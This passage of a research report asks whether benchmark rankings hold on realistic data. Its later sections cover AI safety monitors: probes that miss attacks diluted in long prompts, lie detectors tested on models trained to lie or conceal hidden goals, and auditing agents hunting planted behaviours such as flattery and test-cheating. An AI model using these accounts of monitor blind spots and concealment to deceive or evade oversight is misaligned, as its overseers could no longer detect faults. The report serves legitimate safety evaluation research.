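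Whether rankings hold probably also depends on how similar the candidates are. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener et al., 2021) compared 500 network designs across several datasets. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the other datasets when the networks were trained on each from scratch, and a better one when they were first trained on ImageNet. The 500 designs all needed about the same computation, roughly 3% of what ResNet-152 uses. ImageNot's nine architectures were landmark designs from different years, which makes them much easier to tell apart.

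### Robustness to artificial and natural changes

The studies so far mostly rank whole architectures. Researchers also develop techniques to make an existing classifier more robust, such as training it on distorted pictures. For years they tested these techniques mainly by adding artificial noise, blur or fog to ImageNet photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models, 86 of them with a robustness technique, to see whether success on such tests carries over to unmodified pictures.

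They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on the new pictures and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to ordinary models, which gives the accuracy on the new pictures that one would expect from a model's accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is

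ρ = (accuracy on the new pictures) − β(accuracy on the standard pictures).

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool the classifier, the correlation was −0.05. But ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the rebuilt set almost perfectly. A team could therefore have used ImageNet to find the most accurate model, but not the corruption tests to find the technique that most improved robustness on real photographs.

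Safety methods are also often added to an existing model, so a benchmark that correctly ranks the resulting models may still provide little evidence of which method helped.

On one test with consecutive video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did that much better than their standard accuracy predicted. But the training had lowered their standard accuracy, and the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the same model without the training. A team that ranked the techniques by effective robustness alone would have chosen one that made its classifier worse.

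Taori and colleagues describe the artificial changes as edits to pixels, whereas real photographs also differ in their objects, composition and lighting. A technique that teaches a model to tolerate noise may not help with an unusual viewpoint. Some robustness does transfer, and results on certain single corruptions, such as blur, predicted robustness to natural changes better than the average over all corruptions did. DeepAugment, which trains on artificially transformed images, also helped on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions when combined with a similar technique. Only training on much more varied data improved robustness to several kinds of natural change, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

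The same study shows that a common way to make benchmarks harder, keeping only the cases a current model gets wrong, can distort comparisons between models. ImageNet-A includes only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, so the benchmark could hardly rank them. Among better models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A, which exaggerated the newer models' progress.

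### Deciding when to distrust a classifier

Some methods estimate how likely a classifier is to be wrong, so that a person can take over the doubtful cases. Their job is much like a safety monitor's. Filos and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, tested several on retina photographs, where a system would refer a patient to a doctor if it was unsure of its diagnosis. Researchers had previously compared such methods mostly on small standard datasets, and some that excelled there did worse than simpler baselines on the retina photographs. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that their uncertainty estimates had become too specialised to the small datasets.

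In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues (2022) ranked many ways of scoring a classifier's confidence on several kinds of images. The simplest baseline, the softmax response, is the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer. On seven tests with camera-trap photographs, everyday images and tissue slides, it ranked between second and ninth for one type of network. Averaging this probability over several runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, ranked between first and fifth. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate confidence, ranked twelfth on camera-trap photographs and first on one set of tissue slides.

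Tested only on those slides, ConfidNet would have looked like the best method available. Beating the baseline on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a new method will beat it elsewhere. Because the comparison is between test sets, it does not show which method would work best in a hospital.

### Simulated and physical robots

Robotics allows a direct comparison because researchers can run the same program in a simulator and on a real robot. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then had nine programs navigate to given points in both the real and virtual laboratories. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

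The simulated robot could slide along a wall after hitting it, and some programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts. A physical robot that hits a wall stops or gets stuck. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including the sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. The simulated ranking had failed to match the real one largely because some programs exploited this one flaw more than others. However, settings chosen to make simulated results match one set of real runs may produce a weaker match for new programs or in another building.

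Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm to move like the real one, and they reported strong correlations with real performance. They also proposed a measure that takes into account how much each ranking mistake costs. If r is a method's real performance, the violation for a pair of methods i and j is

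V(i, j) = |r(i) − r(j)| if the simulator orders the pair wrongly, and 0 otherwise.

The mean maximum rank violation averages each method's largest violation over all methods. In the earlier example with five monitors, swapping the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other gives (10 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 10)/5 = 8 points. Reversing the order of the bottom three instead gives (0 + 0 + 20 + 10 + 20)/5 = 10 points. Unlike Kendall's tau, the measure barely penalises a swap between two nearly equal methods. But it gives the second case a worse score even though the team picks the right monitor there, so it cannot replace selection regret.

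### Seismic processing

Oil and gas companies send waves into the ground, record what comes back, and use software to clean the recordings. *SPBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 neural-network methods for this kind of work. For four tasks, it ranked methods separately on synthetic and field data.

| Task | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered oppositely | Change in score on field data |
|---|---|---|---|
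| Removing random noise | 0.73 | about 14% | 70% of methods lose more than 1 decibel |
| Filling in missing recordings | 0.49 | about 26% | median loss of 2.7 decibels |
| Removing surface waves | 0.38 | about 31% | not given |
| Separating overlapping signals | 0.24 | about 38% | median gain of 5.6 decibels |

The shares of reversed pairs are calculated from Kendall's tau, assuming there are no ties. Changes in score would have predicted changes in ranking poorly. Every method scored higher on field data at separating overlapping signals, but the ranking was less stable on this task than on any other.

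In signal separation, a method called SCRN won on both synthetic and real data, so a team that chose by the synthetic ranking would have picked the best method for real data, despite a tau of 0.24. In filling in missing recordings, the top three changed completely, although tau was twice as high. The size of the gaps between the top methods may explain the difference. In a representative synthetic test of signal separation, SCRN led by almost 2 decibels. In one for missing recordings, the top three methods scored 16.54, 16.55 and 16.56 decibels, and one of them varied by about 0.46 decibels between training runs, so which of the three came first was mostly chance.

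Two features of the study design limit what these results can show about real use. For at least three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues used what this report calls production-like data: they took real recordings and added the noise, gaps or overlap themselves, so that they could compare each method's output with a clean original. They also trained every method separately on each kind of data, so their comparison tests whether the better design stays better when it can learn from field data. A monitor that a company tunes on synthetic prompts and then installs unchanged has the harder task of handling field data without having learned from it.

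Rankings also changed with the strength of the interference. For random noise, the rankings at the weakest and strongest levels agreed fairly well, with a tau of 0.75. For surface waves, tau was 0.42, and a method called ResUNet fell from first place to seventh. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface waves, unlike random noise, overlap with the useful signal in a structured way, but they have not tested this. Similarly, a safety benchmark's ranking of methods on crude attacks may not hold for attacks that closely resemble ordinary use.

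*SPBench* also tests a proxy score on real field data. One of its tasks is to mark when the first wave reaches each sensor. Neighbouring sensors should receive the wave at similar times, so the researchers score how smoothly the marked times change with distance, which they can do without knowing the correct times. Across three surveys, this score ranked ten methods much as their average error did, with a mean tau of 0.88.

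The agreement depends on what counts as good performance. Tau fell to 0.24 under a strict measure, the share of marks within one time step of the right answer. On one survey, STUNet had by far the lowest average error but placed only 24% of its marks within one time step, while a rival with nearly seven times its average error placed 67%. The smoothness score also cannot detect when a method marks every wave late by the same amount.

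### Synthetic questions and equations

van Elburg and colleagues found that synthetic questions ordered search settings fairly well and language models poorly. Their four search settings were plain variations on one system, which retrieved one, five or ten passages, or ten without a minimum relevance. More passages usually helped on both kinds of questions.

The five language models differed in many more ways, and their rankings disagreed even on measures that use no reference answer. So the synthetic reference answers cannot be the only cause, and the difference between real and synthetic questions probably played a part.

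It is hard to judge from such cases how closely synthetic data must resemble real data, because each has only one synthetic version. In *Synthics*, Vepsäläinen (2026) compared several versions by using each to choose among 20 configurations of a prediction program for physics data. Synthetic data from equations that imitated the structure of real physics equations led to the sixth-best configuration on average. Data from random equations led to the tenth-best, about what a blind choice would give, and pure noise led to the nineteenth.

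Tuning on real data also led to the sixth-best configuration on average, so the realistic synthetic data did as well as real data. Matching real data is a useful standard for any benchmark, since even real samples predict performance on new cases imperfectly. Tuning on noise did worse than chance, plausibly because noise contains nothing to learn and so favours configurations that learn as little as possible. These configurations do badly when there is a real pattern to find.

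### Why some orders held

Large changes in the data or scores did not by themselves change the rankings. ImageNot looks very different from ImageNet, and the best accuracy on it was about 25 points lower, but the order of the methods was identical. Retraining the methods on the new data did not guarantee a stable order, since Liu and colleagues also did this and their rankings changed.

Clear gaps between the candidates helped rankings hold. They probably contributed to the stability on ImageNot, and a large lead may have kept SCRN in first place while most of the ranking below it changed. Where the candidates were nearly tied, as with the methods for missing recordings, the winner changed. But large gaps were not enough on the practical image datasets. The better ImageNet models differed by many points on ImageNet, yet their order there predicted little about their order on those datasets.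 A lead on the benchmark carries over only if it comes from an ability that the new task also requires.

Rankings failed most clearly when some methods had an advantage that existed only in the benchmark. Navigation programs slid along simulated walls, and classifiers learned to tolerate artificial noise that real photographs rarely contain. In the robot study, researchers could find the flaw because they had real runs to compare with the simulation, and removing the flaw restored most of the agreement. Rankings were more reliable when the candidates shared their main strengths and weaknesses, as the four search settings did.

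## Do monitors and detectors keep their ranking on realistic data?

Google DeepMind's attention and MultiMax probes for Gemini swap places when attacks move from short prompts to long ones, and the reason lies in how a probe turns many scores into one. Gemini splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of internal activations for each. A probe gives every token a score v and must then combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them:

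score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. In a 500-token prompt, the average is (500 − 400)/500 = 0.2, so the probe raises an alarm. If the same request is among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −1, so the probe raises no alarm.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others:

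score = (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ).

This helps, but only up to a point. If the harmful tokens get 100 times the weight of the others, the score is about 4.8 in the short prompt and still −0.9 in the long one. A MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by using only the highest-scoring token, which scores 5 in both. (In practice it adds up the maxima of several scoring rules.)

Taking the maximum creates a different problem, because a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set it off 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 8.6% of the time.

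### Probes on short and long prompts

The results that Kramár and colleagues report fit this account.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Published total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

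The attention and MultiMax probes each flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, but the attention probe flagged 10% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 5% for the MultiMax probe.

The published total error, a weighted average of nine error rates, ranks the attention probe ahead of the MultiMax probe. It weights false positives on ordinary prompts heavily because real attacks are rare, so the MultiMax probe's 7.76% adds a lot to its total. But the ranking depends on the exact weights. The paper's formula gives a weight of 50 to each false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to each miss rate, and 2 to each false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. With these weights, the published error rates give totals of about 7.3% for the attention probe and 7.0% for the MultiMax probe, which reverses the order. The published totals instead fit a miss weight of 2. The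 order flips at a miss weight of about 4.5, and near that point a slight change in how much a company cares about missed attacks would change which probe it chooses.

The windowed probe would be a better choice than either. It averages scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage and one odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. When the researchers resampled their training runs, it beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and the MultiMax probe more than 99.9% of the time. A test with only ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions and plain short attacks would have missed this. With the formula's weights, the attention probe comes last of the three on all nine sets but first on those three, with 1.5% against 1.6% for the windowed probe and 1.8% for the MultiMax probe (lower is better).

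Attention probes can work well when their training data resembles the test data. They did very well on public datasets where both came from the same distribution, and the last row of the table shows that an attention probe trained on long prompts handles them well. That training cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone.

The prompted monitors, which all used the same instructions, also ranked differently on short and long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed fewer short attacks than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (11% against 16%), although it flagged more harmless short prompts. On long prompts, each flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones, but Flash-Lite missed 55% of the attacks and Pro missed 13%.

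The researchers made the production-like long prompts by having Gemini name public code repositories related to a short request, then placing the request before, after or between the repositories. The harmless requests came from real coding traffic with personal details removed, while the attacks came from a curated set. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. Most long prompts in real use are probably much shorter, so dilution would be weaker. A fixed set of attacks can also overstate how well a defence works against people who adapt to it.

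### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Lie detectors are monitors meant to detect when a language model says something it believes to be false. Researchers often test them by instructing a model to lie, so that they know which answers are lies. The usual score is again AUC, here the probability that a lie scores higher than an honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector below 0.5 tends to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

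In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models answer questions in scenarios that gave them something to hide. In one, an AI managing deliveries to a refugee shelter knows that only 60% of the promised food arrived. Most of the lies followed an instruction to deceive, but some were spontaneous. The researchers compared each lie with the truthful answer in the same scenario, so differences between scenarios could not explain the scores. The paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies but much lower on spontaneous ones.

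| Detector's training data | Llama with 8 billion parameters | Llama with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Answers by people or other models | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Testing only on instructed lies would have shown two excellent detectors with little difference between them. But on the larger model's spontaneous lies, one is useful and the other is close to guessing. This gap is roughly three standard errors, given 122 spontaneous lies. The gap on the smaller model is less than two standard errors and could be noise.

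A test that mixes the two kinds of lie can hide a detector's failure on spontaneous lies if they are rare. They made up about 4% of the larger model's lies. A detector that separated every instructed lie from the honest answers but guessed on the spontaneous ones would still have an overall AUC of about 0.98, the figure Hollinsworth and colleagues report for the 70-billion-parameter model.

They do not consider the result strong evidence that the detectors are broken. Many of the missed lies mislead by omission or euphemism, and several reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one scenario, both answers admit that explosives passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the detector gives both a score of 0.09. The label "lie" may therefore be doubtful for some of the apparent failures.

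### Trained lies

A model that learned in training to conceal something is closer to what safety researchers fear than one that lies because the prompt says so. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 such models, called model organisms, for *Did you lie?*. One of them notes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates her text into French, and then denies knowing her gender. The researchers compared four detectors on such lies and on prompted ones, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

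Three of the detectors use the model's activations or the probabilities it gives to its answers. Their median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies told by the models from which the organisms were made. On the trained lies, two of them scored 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing, while the third, Did-You-Lie, scored 0.65. Did-You-Lie reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The three detectors' scores on prompted lies were so close that they were a weak guide to which would score highest on the trained lies.

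The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. Its lead is partly an artefact of how the researchers selected organisms for the test. They confirmed that an organism was lying by checking its reasoning to show that it believed the opposite of what it said. This check would have excluded any organism whose reasoning hid its beliefs, and a detector that reads reasoning would fail on those organisms.

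In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion about probes in the setting that Cooney and colleagues had used. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts. They made three quarters of these by adding a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, to an existing dataset. When two model organisms denied the same hidden goal and only one was lying, the best probe told the denials apart with an AUC of 0.995. The earlier probes' poor results therefore did not reflect a limit of probes in general. A benchmark ranks particular trained detectors, and different training data can move a whole type of detector from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

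*Telling FIBS* is also the best evidence here that a detector can learn from mostly artificial data and still work in more realistic conditions. The researchers tested their probes on AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. Some of the agents had secret instructions to also do something harmful. In one set of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

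These narrow leads could change in real use. Probes did well in both settings, but *Telling FIBS* used a different follow-up question for the agent in each. The BashArena question was specifically about a hidden side task, because broader questions caused false alarms in long sessions. A company would not know in advance which question suits the misbehaviour it will face. The text monitors also had no access to the agents' reasoning, which many real monitors can read.

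### Which detector is best for which lie

Several papers compare many detectors across kinds of lie, and the leader changes often. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six sorts of probe and tested each on four sets of lies. In the first set, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In the second, it hides that it knows the user's gender. In the third, it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and in the fourth it denies knowing the answer to such a question. These are the AUCs for probes that read a layer two thirds of the way through the model:

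| Probe | False claims about itself | Hidden gender | Wrong answers | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | **0.84** | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Repeated projection (INLP) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Two-dimensional (Truth2D) | 0.80 | **0.61** | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Polynomial | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | **0.44** | 0.12 |
| Difference of averages | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | **0.19** |
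| Kendall's tau with the first column | | 0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |

A different probe scores highest in each column. Based on the taus, which are calculated from the published scores, the ranking on false claims moderately predicts the ranking on hidden gender but does not predict the other two. The best layer to read also changes. Logistic regression scores higher at the deeper layer on false claims (0.84 against 0.76) but at an earlier one on wrong answers (0.64 against 0.31).

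In the last two columns, however, every probe is worse than guessing, so "best" means little there. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on half of each set, and these reached 0.82 and 0.95 on the other half at the same layer, so the activations did contain the information. The ordinary probes had learned a pattern that is reversed for these lies. Some labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues report noisy labels in the benchmark's questions about dangerous subjects. They also found only limited evidence that earlier model organisms believed the opposite of what they said, since a model may have learned to give a stock reply.

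A team that must pick one detector can lose performance by using it everywhere. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes with different pairs of instructions, one asking for honesty and the other for some form of deception, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The pair that did best on average in a small validation sample reached 0.721, while choosing the best deception-specific pair for each dataset gave 0.797, about 0.076 higher.

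That figure is probably too high, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset using the scores on that same dataset. With 23 pairs of instructions to choose from, some pairs scored best by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest gain. On questions where a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. On the easiest dataset, where a model has explicit instructions to lie, the best pair raised it by only 0.001, so a benchmark containing only such lies would have made the choice of instructions look unimportant.

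All of these datasets are constructed, so comparing results across them only compares one proxy with another. The results show that how detectors rank on one kind of lie poorly predicts how they rank on other kinds. Nobody knows which kinds will matter most in real use, because researchers lack clear examples of highly capable models that lie to protect their own goals.

### Hallucination detectors

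A hallucination is a fluent but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucination detectors are a useful comparison because researchers can keep the questions and answers fixed and change only the labels. For years, many papers labelled an answer as a hallucination if it had a low ROUGE score, which measures how many words the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels by using a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each answer was correct.

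The language model's new labels agreed with people much better than ROUGE's did. Three annotators checked 200 answers, and the agreement score was 0.72 for the language model and 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the language model and ROUGE disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller on typical answers.

The order of the detectors changed too. Of the four that matter here, semantic entropy samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's activations are. The table uses each detector's mean AUC over three sets of questions, with the language model's labels taken as the truth.

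| Model and prompt | Winner with ROUGE labels | Winner with judged labels | Kendall's tau | Selection regret (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | eRank | Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.122 |
| Llama, five examples | Perplexity | Perplexity | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mistral, no examples | Eigenscore | Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, five examples | eRank | Semantic entropy | −0.20 | 0.035 |

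The taus and regrets come from the published scores of six detectors in the rows without examples and five in the rows with them. The top-ranked detector changed in three of the four cases. With Mistral and five example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy went from last place to first. The examples brought the two sets of scores closer together on average, but the rankings agreed less than they did without examples.

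The likely cause is answer length. A long answer contains many words that a short reference lacks, so it gets a low ROUGE score even when it is right. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold for being counted as correct. Some detectors' scores also depend strongly on length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. When the labels wrongly count long answers as hallucinations, a detector that flags those answers is scored as correct.

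Length has some value as a signal, because wrong answers also tended to be longer according to the better labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUC of 0.71 on Mistral, higher than every detector except semantic entropy. Length is therefore a useful baseline, since a complicated detector that can't beat it probably hasn't learned much about truth.

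The test data can give away the answer in other ways. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on 12 models and six collections of text. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the model, scored almost perfectly because of artefacts in how the benchmarks were built. After the researchers controlled for these artefacts, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and DRIFT, two trained probes that read the model's upper layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed DRIFT, so SAPLMA's result is more independent.

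In both papers, some detectors held up much better than others when the test improved. Better labels or a trivial baseline were enough to show that the old ranking was unreliable, without live traffic.

### Real conversations and live traffic

Probes trained on synthetic data can also be applied directly to conversations between real people and assistants. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does this to find conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and at first, particular words in them revealed whether the stakes were high. The researchers then evaluated the probes on outside datasets, including real dialogues, multi-turn conversations, and cases involving tools or psychological harm.

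At least one design from this work, developed with synthetic training data, has since done well on production-like data in a harder test on another task. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the rule that takes the highest average over a moving window of tokens. Kramár and colleagues combined it with an attention probe to make the windowed probe they selected for Gemini.

The real dialogues still differ from live use. GPT-4o labelled them by the same process as the synthetic data, so a probe that had learned the quirks of GPT-4o's high-stakes labels would have an advantage on both. The researchers also discarded ambiguous conversations and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. A deployed monitor would have to handle ambiguous conversations, and most of its traffic would probably be low-stakes. Success on real dialogues shows that a probe transfers, but checking whether a synthetic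 test ranks probes correctly requires scores for the same set of probes on both kinds of data.

No published study appears to test whether guard classifiers keep their benchmark ranking on live traffic that includes real attacks. The nearest case is *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber on blocking requests that fall outside what a customer-service agent is meant to do. It tested five models on three sets of harmless requests that represent production traffic and on separate sets of off-topic requests and attacks.

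| Model | Random harmless requests approved | General attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 11% | 81 ms |

The five models ranked in the same order on all three sets of harmless requests, which is some evidence that a ranking can hold across different samples of production traffic. But that order is little guide to how well the models catch attacks, since the model that approved the most harmless requests also let through the most attacks. A benchmark that scored only the attacks caught would have ranked that model last. Uber deployed it anyway, because it wanted to avoid blocking real customers and the runner-up was too slow.

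Pal and colleagues compared different instructions for the model only on PAGE, a largely synthetic benchmark they built. The model approved 25.0% of unwanted requests when given a general description of the agent, and 4.7% when given a list of permitted requests that the researchers had refined after studying earlier mistakes. It blocked about the same share of legitimate requests in both cases, just under 4%. A different proportion of unwanted requests in live traffic could not by itself reverse this result, because the list does at least as well on both kinds of request.

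The same is not true of adding their list of forbidden requests, which caught slightly more unwanted requests but raised the share of legitimate ones blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. On PAGE's main set, where about 43% of requests should be blocked, accuracy fell by only one percentage point. It would fall by more than four points if nearly all of an agent's traffic were legitimate.

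## Do auditing and interpretability tools keep their ranking when put to use?

An auditing tool has to help someone find a fault that nobody has described yet, whereas a monitor looks for a known kind of misuse. Researchers usually compare auditing tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invent citations about AI safety.

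The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared, and others on 6,000 example conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training, which produced 56 models.

An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, chatted with each model and then listed ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. The agent made 16 runs per model in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 with an added tool.

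Three of the tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. Text completion has it continue raw text outside any chat, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling has it continue a reply whose first words the agent has chosen. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

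| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester that is also used to compare models | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which pushes the model's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

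### The order depends on the target

Most of scaffolded text completion's lead came from the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models after the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% after the stronger. Because the four groups of models are the same size, its overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may be especially likely to reveal it when continuing a document.

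Five of the tools read or change the model's activations. On the easiest group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, these tools raised success on average from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, they changed success by less than one point. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. The average activation tool would therefore have ranked above plain chat on a benchmark with only the easiest group, but below it on one with only the models given the stronger training.

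On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than having no added tool, and none added more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool on this group and success rates of around 22%, the standard error of the difference between two tools could be as large as 4 points, so even the best tool's lead may be noise.

Tuning may explain part of the activation tools' advantage on the easiest group. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against disclosure, and included these models in the overall results. On one of them, which is sceptical of AI regulation, plain chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, raised this to 8. But tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because half of the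 12 models were conversation-trained, and the activation tools barely helped on conversation-trained models.

The ranking also depends on which behaviours are tested. With Petri's reports, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with plain chat. But it found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Across both behaviours, the agent succeeded in 78 of 128 runs with Petri and 77 with plain chat. Petri ranks below plain chat overall, but might have ranked above it if more of the planted behaviours had resembled deference.

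### Finding evidence and using it

Full agent runs are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools with two cheaper static tests. In the first, a language model reads a tool's output in a single pass and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the second, a language model that is told the hidden behaviour judges whether each piece of output would lead an auditor to it. The tool's score on this second test is the share of audited models for which at least a tenth of the pieces would do so. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that judging a tool in isolation may misrepresent its practical value.

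The static tests also use different inputs from the agent runs. In the static test of text completion, the model continues the single word "Dear" 50 times, while the agent chooses its own text. The static test of sparse autoencoders uses activations from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent sees results from 50 prompts. Some of the disagreement between the static tests and the agent runs may therefore come from the inputs rather than from the agent.

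One cause, according to *AuditBench*, is that the agent underuses its tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding supplies the variety and persistence that the agent lacks, which is why text completion ranks first with scaffolding but just below plain chat without it. *AuditBench* therefore ranks each tool in combination with its scaffolding and a particular agent, and a more capable agent might need less help.

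Tools can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of the runs that used the summaries, the agent spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that almost never came up otherwise. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the easiest group, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

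Sometimes the agent has the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. On this model, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Recognising that such a clue fits a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the clue, so the static test in which the judge knows the behaviour can overrate a tool.

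People also use tools differently when a test makes them pay attention. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI's judgments about whether a plate of food was high in fat. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, while 65 people did a more realistic task in which they made their own decisions with its advice.

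| | Similar plates | Listed ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
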